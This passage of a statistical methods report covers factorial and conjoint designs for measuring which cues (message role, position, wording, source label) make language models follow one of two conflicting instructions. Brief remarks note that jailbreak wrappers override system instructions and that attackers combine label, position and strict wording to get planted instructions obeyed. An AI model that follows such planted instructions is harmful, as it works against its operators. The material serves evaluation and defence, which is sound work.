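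Even a main effect can depend on the scale. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in a 2×2 design is always uninterpretable. Among the four plain cells, the smallest is role's main effect of 0.10, against 0.30 for position and 0.20 for the interaction (as a half-difference). Suppose we measure compliance by the average number of attempts needed for the model to follow the target, which is 1 divided by the share. The system cells then need 3.33 and 1.25 attempts, an average of 2.29, and the user cells need 2.50 and 2.00, an average of 2.25. The user role is now slightly better, which reverses the sign of the effect. I would not use attempts as the headline measure of an audit, but it is a sensible quantity.

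The same issue affects logit regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, which adds up effects in log-odds. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the coefficient on a product term does not measure the interaction in probability and can have the opposite sign. In the four cells where the target comes last, strong wording multiplies the odds of following the target by 1.5 in the user role (from 1 to 1.5) and by 2.25 in the system role (from 4 to 9). A logit regression on these cells would give a role-by-wording coefficient of 0.41, the logarithm of 2.25 / 1.5, although the interaction in shares is zero.

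If strong wording had multiplied the odds by only 1.6 in the system role, the interaction coefficient would still be positive, because 1.6 is more than 1.5. But the share would rise from 0.80 to about 0.865, a gain of 6.5 points against 10 in the user role, so the interaction in shares would be negative. Misreading the interaction coefficient is a common mistake. In *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, Norton, Wang and Ai describe a review of 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly. They recommend converting the model's predictions back into probabilities and taking the difference of differences of those probabilities.

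The better scale depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how many more replies will follow a policy needs shares, while log-odds are more useful for comparing how strongly a cue affects models that start from very different rates. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that two Llama models followed the system instruction in at most 2% of replies when the user's instruction had a jailbreak wrapper. If a firmer system instruction raised the rate from 1% to 2%, the share would rise by only one percentage point, but the change in log-odds would be about as large as going from 50% to 67%. Publishing the share for every cell lets readers do either calculation.

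### Repeated replies are not independent evidence

The shares in a real experiment are estimates, and their precision depends on the number of independent observations. Suppose an experimenter writes 100 scenarios, each with its own task and pair of conflicting instructions, and collects ten replies to each scenario in each cell. That makes 1,000 replies per cell, but the ten replies to one prompt mostly repeat the same information about that scenario. Counting them as independent observations is a mistake that Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls pseudoreplication. He gives the example of a network simulation in which a million data packets from a single run count as only one experiment.

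*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses a formula from survey sampling to measure the problem. The variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of replies per scenario and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same scenario. If ρ is 0.3 and n is 10, the factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 replies are worth about 270 independent ones. For a share near one half, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points, while the usual formula for independent replies gives 1.6. An underestimate of this size may be typical. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that standard errors in common evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

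Sampling more replies per scenario reduces the standard error only up to a point. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into prediction variance, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, and data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging many replies removes the prediction variance but not the data variance. In the example, a hundred replies per scenario instead of ten would reduce the standard error only from 3.0 points to about 2.8, while doubling the number of scenarios would reduce it to 2.2.

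The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a scenario. The 114,800 prompts that Balp-Straffon and colleagues sent to each model came from only 41 conflicts, with 2,800 prompts for each. The number of conflicts limits the precision of any estimate meant to apply to instruction conflicts in general. Even with a correlation of only 0.1 between responses within a conflict, the 114,800 prompts would estimate a model's overall compliance about as precisely as 400 independent ones. Laddha and colleagues took the same view when writing their benchmark. In their guide for scenario authors, they described fifty variants of one skeleton as "one item wearing fifty costumes" and banned templates for that reason.

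A cluster bootstrap takes this into account without any formula:

1. Draw 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all of a scenario's replies, from all eight cells, every time it is drawn.
3. Recalculate the main effects and interactions from this new set.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results for each effect.

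Laddha and colleagues compute their intervals this way, with 2,000 resamples. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes a function for it. An alternative is a mixed-effects regression, which gives each scenario its own baseline and should also let each cue's effect vary between scenarios.

Neither method works well with very few scenarios. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters, below which the usual corrections tend to give intervals that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

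### Comparing cells within a scenario

Scenarios differ widely in how often the model follows the target. Suppose a model follows the target in 90% of replies to one scenario and 20% of replies to another, and that moving the target from the user message to the system message lowers these rates to 80% and 10%. The scenarios are 70 points apart, but the effect of role is 10 points in both. An experimenter who sends every scenario in every cell can compare the two roles within each scenario, which cancels the differences between scenarios. If half the scenarios went to the system cells and the other half to the user cells, those differences would add noise to the estimate of role's effect.

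Wang gives the example of comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate error bars for each model, the gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging many replies to each problem, lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The same calculation applies to comparing one model in two layouts.

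If a model never gives a decided reply to a scenario in one of the layouts, no paired difference can be computed for that scenario. Laddha and colleagues leave such scenarios out of their paired contrasts, so their paired differences don't always match the gap between the two rates they report.

The order in which the experimenter sends the prompts can matter too. Krishnamachari advises shuffling the conditions within each block instead of running one condition in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Otherwise, a silent update to a hosted model between the two batches would look like an effect of the cue.

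### Testing many effects at once

A 2×2×2 design yields seven effects: three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. Testing all seven on 26 models requires 182 tests. If no cue had any effect, about nine of these would still be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the chance of any false positives. With seven tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 7, the next below 0.05 / 6, and so on until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results that pass. Laddha and colleagues ran 2,103 tests, of which 1,299 passed Benjamini-Hochberg and 892 passed Holm. The counts in their main text, such as an effect appearing in 25 of 26 configurations, are mostly based on uncorrected intervals.

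Neither correction covers patterns that researchers notice only after looking at the data. To test such patterns, Laddha and colleagues split their scenarios into two fixed halves, searched for patterns in one half and tested them unchanged on the other. They decided to analyse the role comparison separately for tool and file-writing tasks because of this kind of search.

A subtler mistake is to infer an interaction because one simple effect is significant and another isn't. An interaction is a difference between simple effects, so the experimenter has to test that difference. Suppose role has an effect of 0.20 in one position and 0.10 in the other, each with a standard error of 0.08. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.11, which is weak evidence that the effect of role depends on position.

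### Why interactions need more data

Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects. To see why, suppose N independent replies are spread evenly over the cells, and each has a standard deviation of σ. The variance of an average is σ² divided by the number of replies in it, and when independent averages are added or subtracted, their variances add.

A main effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 replies each. Its variance is 2 × σ² / (N/2) = 4σ²/N, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. A difference of differences uses four averages of N/4 replies each. Its variance is 4 × σ² / (N/4) = 16σ²/N, so its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. The table also includes the other effects in the design and gives figures for 800 replies with σ = 0.5, the value of σ when the share is one half.

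| Effect | Standard error | With 800 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 2σ/√N | 0.035 |
| Simple effect of role at one position | 2.83σ/√N | 0.050 |
| Two-way interaction (difference of differences) | 4σ/√N | 0.071 |
| Three-way interaction | 8σ/√N | 0.141 |

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level if the effect is 2.8 times its standard error. With 800 replies, a main effect of 0.10 just meets that standard. An interaction of 0.05, where role adds 0.075 in one position and 0.125 in the other, is half as large and has twice the standard error, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large, about 0.7. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of replies, so raising the ratio back to 2.8 takes 4² = 16 times as many replies, or 12,800.

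With the original 800, the chance of detecting the interaction is about 10%. Gelman adds that a significant result would then be badly misleading, because only a large overestimate can reach significance. In his simulation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true value. A similar exaggeration here would mean reporting an interaction of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.05.

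The factor of sixteen applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman considers this a reasonable default assumption for psychology and medicine, where a treatment that works usually works to a similar degree for different groups. An interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the data, and one twice as large needs no more than the main effect does. In the eight-cell example, the role-by-position interaction is 0.40, four times role's main effect, so about 200 replies would be enough to detect it.

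These figures hold only if every reply is independent. With several replies per scenario, the experimenter should instead run a pilot, calculate the interaction within each scenario, and use how much it varies between scenarios to work out how many the full experiment needs. Sending the same scenarios sixteen times as often would reduce the noise in the replies but not the variation between scenarios.

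## What testing one factor at a time misses

Because estimating interactions takes so much data, an auditor may prefer to ignore them and change one cue at a time. Such an audit compares a baseline prompt with prompts that each differ from it in one cue. With three cues, the audit needs four cells instead of eight.

### The eight-cell example again

Suppose an auditor tests the imaginary model from the previous section, using a plainly worded user message placed first as the baseline.

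| Prompt | Cue changed | Share following the target | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, first, plain | None | 0.40 | |
| System, first, plain | Role | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| User, last, plain | Position | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| User, first, strong | Wording | 0.50 | +0.10 |

All three estimates are correct as simple effects at the baseline, but adding them up can give the wrong prediction for a prompt that differs in several cues. For a strongly worded system message placed last, the sum is 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.50, but the true share is 0.90. Collecting more replies to the same four prompts would make the auditor more confident in 0.50 without correcting the error.

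A second auditor starts from a plainly worded user message placed last. Moving that instruction to the system role raises the share from 0.50 to 0.80, so this auditor reports a role effect of +0.30. The two auditors disagree about whether the system role helps, although neither has made a measurement error. Adding up the second auditor's separately measured effects also gives the wrong share for a strongly worded system message placed first, 0.80 instead of the true 0.40.

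### The cost in precision

Changing one cue at a time also uses replies inefficiently. Suppose an audit of k cues spreads N independent replies evenly over its k + 1 cells, and each reply has a standard deviation of σ. Each estimated effect is the difference between the means of two cells with N/(k + 1) replies each, so its variance is 2(k + 1)σ²/N. An estimated main effect in a two-level factorial with N replies has a variance of 4σ²/N. The one-at-a-time audit therefore needs (k + 1)/2 times as many replies for the same precision.

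With three cues, the one-at-a-time audit would need twice as many replies to match a factorial, or 1,600 replies to match a factorial with 800. With seven cues, it would need four times as many.

The auditor can recover part of the loss by sending the baseline prompt more often, since every comparison uses it. The best split gives the baseline √k times as many replies as each other cell, which lowers the ratio to (1 + √k)²/4. For three cues, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.87.

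These ratios compare a simple effect with a main effect, which are the same quantity only when the cues don't interact. If the auditor wants only the simple effects at the baseline, the factorial is the less efficient design. Only two of its 2ᵏ cells give direct evidence about each of those effects, so it needs 2ᵏ/(k + 1) times as many replies as the evenly split audit, or twice as many for three cues and 3.2 times as many for four.

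### Fisher's case for crossing factors

The classic argument for crossing factors comes from Ronald Fisher, a statistician at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. Researchers there often heard that they should ask Nature one question at a time. Fisher (1926) rejected this advice in *The arrangement of field experiments*, writing that Nature, if asked a single question, "will often refuse to answer until some other topic has been discussed". According to Speed (1990), in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*, Fisher could not yet point to a single experiment successfully designed and analysed on the essay's principles when it appeared.

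In *Complex Experiments* (1935), Fisher's colleague Frank Yates imagined one researcher testing fertilizers on what seems to be the best variety of a new crop, while another compares varieties using a standard fertilizer. After three years the second researcher finds a better variety. The first has therefore tested fertilizers on a variety nobody will grow, and the second has compared varieties at a level of fertilizer nobody will use. Each can dismiss the other's work, and neither has the data to reply. The same could happen if one team tested roles using only mild wording and another tested wording using only user messages.

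Yates also reported a real experiment on peas. The table gives the total yield, in pounds, of six plots under each treatment.

| | No nitrogen | Nitrogen | Effect of nitrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No potash | 317.3 | 365.1 | +47.8 |
| Potash | 307.5 | 327.1 | +19.6 |

A researcher who gave every plot potash and varied only the nitrogen would have seen less than half the gain available without potash. Yates thought this researcher would dismiss nitrogen as trivial, a serious mistake if the yields were about right. But the interaction between nitrogen and potash was not statistically significant, so without similar results from other experiments, Yates considered the average effect of nitrogen, +33.7, the best estimate. The pea experiment therefore illustrates the risk of varying one factor at a time, but doesn't establish that nitrogen's effect depended on potash in that field.

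Fisher expanded the argument in *The Design of Experiments* (1935; second edition 1937). Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, identify four benefits in it, including the two already described, knowledge of interactions and greater precision, and the ability to add minor factors to the same experiment. If an auditor adds a fourth two-level cue but keeps the total number of replies the same, each cell has half as many replies. Every main effect still compares one half of all the replies with the other half, so its standard error barely changes.

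The remaining benefit of a factorial design is what Fisher called a "wider inductive basis". A conclusion reached while other conditions varied is better supported than one reached with everything else fixed, even if the experimenter repeats the fixed version many times. This matters for audits because developers keep rearranging prompts. If the system role helps at both positions and with both wordings, we have some reason to expect it to help in the next layout. An audit from one baseline gives us much less reason to expect that.

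### When one at a time is enough

Some statisticians have defended one-at-a-time plans, mostly for finding a good setting rather than for explaining what each factor does. In "Planning Experiments Seeking Maxima" (1947), Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued that a full factorial uses many of its runs on combinations that early results would have ruled out. Cuthbert Daniel's "One-at-a-Time Plans" (1973) defended one-at-a-time plans for experiments where the effects are large compared with the noise, so each new run is informative by itself.

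The engineer Daniel Frey and colleagues later studied an adaptive version, in which the experimenter keeps each change that helps and reverses each one that doesn't. It can do well even when factors interact, because later changes build on the improvements already made. In the eight-cell example, an auditor who tries the late position first gets 0.50 and keeps it. Switching to the system role then gives 0.80, and adding strong wording gives 0.90, the best of the eight cells. But an auditor who tries the system role first sees the share fall to 0.30, switches back, and finishes at 0.60. Three of the six possible orders reach the best cell. The search also relies on low noise. Replies are yes-or-no outcomes, so even with 200 per cell, the difference between two cells with shares near 0.50 has a standard error of 0.05, and a true gain of 0.10 can easily go undetected.

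One-at-a-time sweeps are also useful for screening. Krishnamachari recommends starting with them when there are many parameters and little time, but warns that they can't find an advantage that depends on a particular combination of two factors. An auditor can check for such interactions with one more test, using a prompt that makes every change at once. In the example, this fifth cell gives 0.90 against a prediction of 0.50, which shows that some cues interact but not which ones. A match would suggest that the cues don't interact but wouldn't prove it, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

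Testing one factor at a time makes the most sense when the deployment is fixed. If a company will use only one prompt layout and wants to know whether to change the wording, the auditor needs only the simple effect of wording at that layout. A factorial design would collect most of its replies under other conditions. However, the baseline must be the layout in use, and if the company is considering two changes together, the auditor should test them together.

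### Format, persona and urgency in coding prompts

An experiment on code generation shows how far such predictions can miss with real models. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, crossed three features of coding prompts, each with three levels:

- The output format was free-form, JSON or XML.
- The system message was absent, named a generic developer, or described a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
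- The request had no urgency, asked for care and accuracy, or described a production outage that threatened someone's job.

Five OpenAI models answered 164 programming problems once in each of the 27 conditions, for 22,140 answers in total. A model could satisfy all the instructions together, so they did not conflict. The outcome was the percentage of problems for which the code passed every test.

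Jadhav and colleagues predicted the score for each prompt with all three features as an auditor testing one feature at a time would. They added the change that each feature produced alone to the score with none of the features. They call these changes main effects, but in this report's terms they are simple effects at the baseline. The table shows four of the eight combinations for GPT-4o-mini, whose baseline score was 73.8%.

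| Combination | Predicted | Observed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, senior developer, moderate urgency | 85.4% | 73.2% | −12.2 |
| JSON, generic developer, extreme urgency | 84.8% | 75.6% | −9.1 |
| XML, senior developer, moderate urgency | 87.2% | 79.3% | −7.9 |
| XML, senior developer, extreme urgency | 87.8% | 84.8% | −3.0 |

All eight combinations fell short of their predictions, by 7.6 points on average. The average shortfall for GPT-4o was 4.2 points. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 exceeded their predictions by 1.7 and 1.3 points, so adding up the effects of single changes would have predicted their results fairly well. Jadhav and colleagues left the reasoning model o3-mini out of this analysis because its single-feature effects were so large that the sums would have reached the 100% maximum.

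The shortfalls that Jadhav and colleagues call degradation are relative to the predicted scores. The worst combination in the table scored only 0.6 points below the bare prompt, and the last one equalled GPT-4o-mini's best score in any condition. The gains from separate features mostly did not add up when the features were combined.

The sign of JSON's effect on GPT-4o-mini depends on which prompts are compared, as it did for the role effect in the invented example. Adding JSON to the bare prompt raised the score by 5.5 points, to 79.3%. Averaged over all the personas and levels of urgency, however, JSON prompts scored 2.7 points lower than free-form prompts (75.4% versus 78.1%).

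The size of the shortfalls is less certain than the table suggests. Jadhav and colleagues call them three-way interactions, but each shortfall also includes every pairwise interaction. In the eight-cell example, the three-way interaction is zero, yet the same calculation gives a gap of 0.40, which comes entirely from the interaction between role and position.

All eight predictions also depend on the same baseline score. Each prediction equals the sum of the three single-feature scores minus twice the baseline, so an unusually low baseline inflates all of them. GPT-4o-mini's baseline of 73.8% was well below its average of about 78.5% over the 27 conditions. If it had solved five more problems with the bare prompt, the average shortfall would have dropped from 7.6 points to about 1.5. Because the eight shortfalls share this baseline, they are not independent confirmations. The significance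 tests don't resolve this, because they test differences between pairs of conditions, not the interaction. Repeating the experiment with several paraphrases of the bare prompt would show how much of the shortfall comes from one unlucky wording.

### Leaving interactions out of the model

An experimenter who crosses the cues properly can still miss the interactions by leaving them out of the regression. Economists call a regression with only the separate factors the "short model" and one that also includes every interaction the "long model". In the eight-cell example, the short model still estimates the main effects correctly. Walwyn and colleagues show algebraically that, in a balanced design with levels coded −1 and +1, adding or dropping the interactions doesn't change the main effects.

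The short model also gets individual cells wrong, but its errors differ from the first auditor's. The table shows the four cells with plain wording. Strong wording adds 0.10 to every number.

| Role and position | True share | One-at-a-time prediction | Short-model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| System, first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| User, last | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
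| System, last | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The one-at-a-time audit is exact in three of these cells and off by 0.40 in the fourth. The short model is off by 0.10 in all four, and anyone relying on it would wrongly choose the system role for an instruction that comes first.

Economists have often used the short model where the long one was needed. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used the short model, and more than half of their results lost statistical significance once the regression included interactions. Those results weren't necessarily false, because adding interactions makes the estimates less precise. In a 2×2 design, the effect of one treatment without the other has a standard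 error √2 times that of the main effect, so an estimate 2.5 standard errors from zero would drop to about 1.8 even if its size stayed the same. But a researcher who wants to know what a programme does by itself can't assume that the short model's estimate is right.

Medical researchers sometimes deliberately assume that treatments don't interact. Walwyn and colleagues describe ISIS-2, a trial that gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase (a drug that dissolves clots), aspirin, both or neither, with placebos in place of the missing drugs. The trial aimed to measure what each drug does alone, but its analysis used all the patients to estimate each drug's effect, on the assumption that neither drug changed the other's effect. According to the trial's report, the effects on deaths appeared additive, which supported the assumption.

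Auditors of instruction conflicts seldom have such support, and a non-significant interaction doesn't provide it. With 800 replies in the eight-cell design, the interaction has a standard error of 0.071. An estimate of zero would be compatible with a true interaction of 0.14 in either direction, which is larger than role's main effect. Dropping every interaction that fails a significance test would therefore remove many real ones.

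The short model is enough when the auditor wants an average over layouts and the design contains those layouts in the right proportions. A company whose customers arrange prompts in many ways might want this average, for example to compare the overall influence of role in two models. But an unbalanced design can distort it. Suppose the system role is used in half the prompts with the target first but only a tenth of those with the target last, with equal numbers of prompts at each position. The short model then gives more weight to the position where the roles are more evenly mixed, and estimates the effect of role as about +0.006, compared with +0.10 under a balanced design.

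## Conjoint analysis and its use on instruction conflicts

In the eight-cell example, the delivery of one instruction varies while the conflicting instruction is always a plainly worded user message. In real conflicts both instructions vary, since a developer may word a policy firmly and a user may cite an official guide. Conjoint analysis varies both at once. The researcher shows a respondent two or more options with randomly chosen features, and works out from many choices how much each feature affects the choice.

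### From measurement theory to survey experiments

The name comes from mathematical psychology. In 1964 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a theory of conjoint measurement. They asked whether, given only a ranking of combinations of two attributes, there is an order-preserving scale on which the attributes' contributions add up, which is equivalent to asking whether any interaction between them can be removed by rescaling.

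Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought conjoint analysis to marketing in 1971, and companies now use it to forecast demand and design products. A respondent might compare televisions that differ in screen size, brand and price. Sociologists developed a similar method, the factorial survey, in the 1970s.

Marketing studies typically showed people a small, hand-picked set of options, called profiles, and fitted a model of how people decide, often one without interactions. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) proposed drawing the profiles at random and estimating average effects without assuming any decision rule. The aim was to avoid confounding, as in an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together, so nobody could tell which one had changed people's opinions.

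In one experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues asked 311 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates with eight randomly assigned attributes, such as religion, age and military service. The attributes could be combined into 186,624 different candidates, and the respondents rated only 3,466 profiles, so most candidates never appeared. But every age and religion appeared hundreds of times, which is enough to estimate its average effect.

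### Defining and estimating the AMCE

That average is the AMCE. Take an attribute with two levels, t₀ and t₁. Let r stand for the profile's other attributes and b for all the attributes of the competing profile. Then:

AMCE = Σ p(r, b) × [Pr(chosen | t₁, r, b) − Pr(chosen | t₀, r, b)]

The bracket is the change in the chance of being chosen when only this attribute changes. The sum runs over every combination of r and b, each weighted by p(r, b). For example, the effect of a candidate's income is the difference in support between a rich candidate and an otherwise identical poor one facing the same opponent, averaged over all combinations of other attributes and opponents.

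Nobody can observe all these contests, so the estimate relies on three assumptions:

- **No carryover.** A respondent would make the same choice in a given pair whatever other pairs they had seen.
- **No profile-order effects.** Swapping the two profiles on the screen would not change the choice.
- **Randomisation.** The attributes are independent of how respondents would choose, and every combination that enters the average had some chance of appearing.

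The experimenter guarantees the third by drawing profiles at random and can partly test the others, for example by comparing the first choice with later ones.

When the draws are independent, the AMCE is the share of profiles with level t₁ that respondents chose, minus the same share for t₀. A linear regression with one indicator for each non-reference level gives all the AMCEs at once. The regression has no interaction terms, but Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) note in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* that it doesn't require the attributes' effects to be additive to estimate the AMCEs.

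The standard errors have to account for correlated choices, because two profiles in a pair can't both be chosen and one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore cluster the standard errors by respondent, which allows any pattern of correlation within one person's answers.

### Turning a conflict into a choice between profiles

In an instruction conflict, each instruction is a profile, its role, phrasing strength and framing are attributes, and the model's reply is the choice. For the naming conflict, the experimenter would:

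1. Fix the task and the two rules, camelCase and snake_case.
2. Draw a role, a wording and a source label at random for each rule separately.
3. Draw which rule comes first.
4. Send the prompt in a new conversation and score the reply.
5. Record two rows of data, one for each instruction, with a 1 for the instruction that the model followed and a 0 for the other.

One prompt might produce these rows:

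| Instruction | Role | Wording | Label | Position | Followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| camelCase | System | Mild preference | Document A | First | 0 |
| snake_case | User | Strict requirement | Official style guide | Last | 1 |

Position doesn't fit the standard conjoint setup because order is a property of the pair. Two instructions can both be strict or both be user messages, but if one comes first, the other must come last. The experimenter also has to drop the usual assumption that profile order has no effect, because order is one of the cues under study. Instead, the experimenter randomises order and adds it to the regression.

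Average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for position and role are harder to compare than they look. Suppose a model follows the later of two instructions in 70% of prompts and the earlier one in 30%. The AMCE of coming last is then 40 points. Now suppose the model instead has an equally strong preference for the system role, following the system instruction 70% of the time when the roles differ and choosing evenly when they match. The AMCE of the system role then depends on how the experimenter assigned the roles.

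| How roles are drawn | System instructions followed | User instructions followed | AMCE of system role |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each in every prompt | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Independently for each instruction | 60% | 40% | 20 points |

If each instruction's role is drawn independently, the two instructions have the same role in half the prompts, and role can't decide which one the model follows. The AMCE for position would then be twice the AMCE for role, even if the model's preferences on the two cues were equally strong. Reporting the win rate only among prompts where the two instructions differ on the cue avoids this distortion.

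The estimated effect of position also illustrates why the two rows from each prompt can't count as separate evidence. With 800 independent prompts and a win rate near one half, the AMCE of coming last has a standard error of 3.5 points. A regression that treats the 1,600 rows as independent would give 2.5 points. Clustering the standard errors by scenario corrects this and also accounts for repeated replies to the same scenario.

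A survey can force respondents to choose, but a model can refuse or mix the two styles. If the experimenter keeps these undecided replies, they code both rows as 0. Dropping the replies instead can reverse a comparison between roles, as in the earlier example.

A chat template may also rule out some combinations of cues, for example by accepting a system message only in first place. Hainmueller and colleagues had the same problem in their study of immigrants, where a profile could list doctor as the job only if it also listed at least two years of college. They compared two jobs only at education levels where both were possible, then averaged those comparisons. Applied to the template, the same procedure compares roles only among instructions that come first, which gives a role effect of −0.10 in the eight-cell example.

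### The matching logit model

A logit model describes the same choices with a score for each instruction. The score adds up a weight for each of the instruction's cues plus some random noise, and the model follows the instruction with the higher score. With a standard choice of noise distribution, this becomes the conditional logit that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1974. For two instructions it depends only on the differences between them:

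log(P₁ / P₂) = c + β_R(R₁ − R₂) + β_W(W₁ − W₂) + β_F(F₁ − F₂) + β_L(L₁ − L₂)

P₁ is the chance that the model follows the camelCase instruction, and P₂ is the chance that it follows the snake_case one. For each instruction, R is 1 if it has a system role, W is 1 if its wording is strict, F is 1 if it has an official label, and L is 1 if it comes last. Each is 0 otherwise. The constant c is the model's preference for camelCase itself. Any cue that the two instructions share cancels out, but L₁ − L₂ is always +1 or −1 because only one of them can come last.

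Suppose the weights are 0.4 for role, 0.4 for wording, 0.6 for framing and 0.8 for position, and c is zero. For the prompt in the table above, the log-odds of camelCase are 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −1.4, which gives a probability of about 20%. Reversing the order changes the last term to +0.8 and raises the probability to 55%.

The logit can predict the outcome for a prompt that the experimenter never sent, which a list of AMCEs alone can't do. But it assumes that the weights add up in log-odds. If the system role helps an instruction only when that instruction comes last, the formula needs an interaction term, such as R₁L₁ − R₂L₂, or its predictions will be wrong. I would report both, using the AMCEs as a summary that needs few assumptions and the logit for predictions, after checking those predictions against held-out prompts.

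### Choosing the mix of prompts

The AMCE's definition includes the weights p(r, b), so changing the mix of prompts can change the AMCE. In the eight-cell example, the system role has an AMCE of +0.10 when half the prompts put the target first and −0.06 when 90% do.

*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai) shows that the gap between two such averages comes from interactions multiplied by the difference in the mix of prompts, so without interactions the mix wouldn't matter. Here the role-by-position interaction is 0.40, and the share of prompts with the target last falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The average therefore changes by 0.40 × (−0.4) = −0.16, from +0.10 to −0.06.

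Most researchers don't deliberately choose how often each level appears. In a review of political science journals from 2014 to 2018, de la Cuesta and colleagues found that 88% of conjoint articles made every level equally likely. Hainmueller and colleagues had recommended this as a default, but it can produce many profiles that are rare in reality. In one study of how gender affects votes, two-thirds of the imaginary Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, compared with three of the 296 Republicans then in Congress.

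With all candidate profiles weighted equally, being a woman had almost no effect on support for a congressional candidate (−0.09 percentage points). That average combined opposite effects in the two parties. When de la Cuesta and colleagues weighted the profiles to resemble actual members of Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones.

An experimenter can estimate a cue's average effect over a target mix of profiles in two ways. One is to draw profiles from that mix. The other is to draw them with equal probabilities and reweight the results with a model that includes two-way interactions. Reweighting is less precise, but it lets several users of the same data apply their own mix. For instruction conflicts, a company could find its target mix by counting layouts in its own prompt logs, while an auditor who publishes results for many companies would do better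 to draw with equal probabilities and release the data for each cell.

For security, the highest success rate in any cell that an attacker can reach is more useful than an AMCE, because an AMCE averages over a mix of prompts, while an attacker looks for whichever combination works best. If an official label gets a planted instruction followed only when the instruction also comes last and uses strict wording, the attacker will use all three.

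### Reference levels, marginal means and majorities

Every AMCE compares a level with a reference level, and the choice of reference can mislead when the experimenter compares groups of respondents, such as two models. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2020) recommended marginal means for such comparisons. A marginal mean is the share of profiles with a given level that respondents chose, averaged over everything else. Suppose two models see conflicts in which each instruction has one of three equally likely labels:

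| Label | Model X follows | Model Y follows |
|---|---|---|
| Document A | 45% | 35% |
| Team note | 45% | 55% |
| Official style guide | 60% | 60% |

The marginal means show that models X and Y follow officially labelled instructions equally often but differ in how often they follow instructions with the other two labels. With "Document A" as the reference, however, the official label has an AMCE of 15 points in X and 25 in Y, which makes Y seem more responsive to official sources. Marginal means avoid this dependence on the reference level, but they still depend on the mix of prompts and on the opposing instructions.

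Egami and Imai (2019) showed that the usual estimates of interactions can also change in relative size when the researcher picks another reference level. Suppose the system role adds nothing to an instruction with mild wording and 12 points to one with firm or strict wording. The interaction between firm wording and role is then 12 points if mild wording is the reference, but zero if strict wording is the reference. Egami and Imai proposed comparing each combination with what the separate average effects would predict. In this example, the average effect of the system role is 8 points, so its effect is 8 points below average with mild wording and 4 points above average with firm or strict wording. These differences are the same whichever wording is the reference.

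A conjoint can also provide evidence that an interaction is small, though a non-significant result alone is not such evidence. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between AI hiring systems. A right to have a person review a rejection raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 points. Wang and colleagues tested whether this right mattered more when the system made more mistakes, and decided before seeing the data that a change of up to 5 points would count as negligible. The 90% confidence interval for the change lay within 3 points of zero. An auditor who wants to claim that role has the same effect in both positions could also set a bound in advance.

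A more basic objection is that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction to what most voters prefer, because an average counts the strength of preferences as well as their direction. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show this in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* Likewise, a cue's average effect across instruction conflicts can have the opposite sign to its effect in most of them. If the system role lowers compliance by 5 points in 80 out of 100 conflicts and raises it by 60 points in the other 20, its average effect is +8 points.

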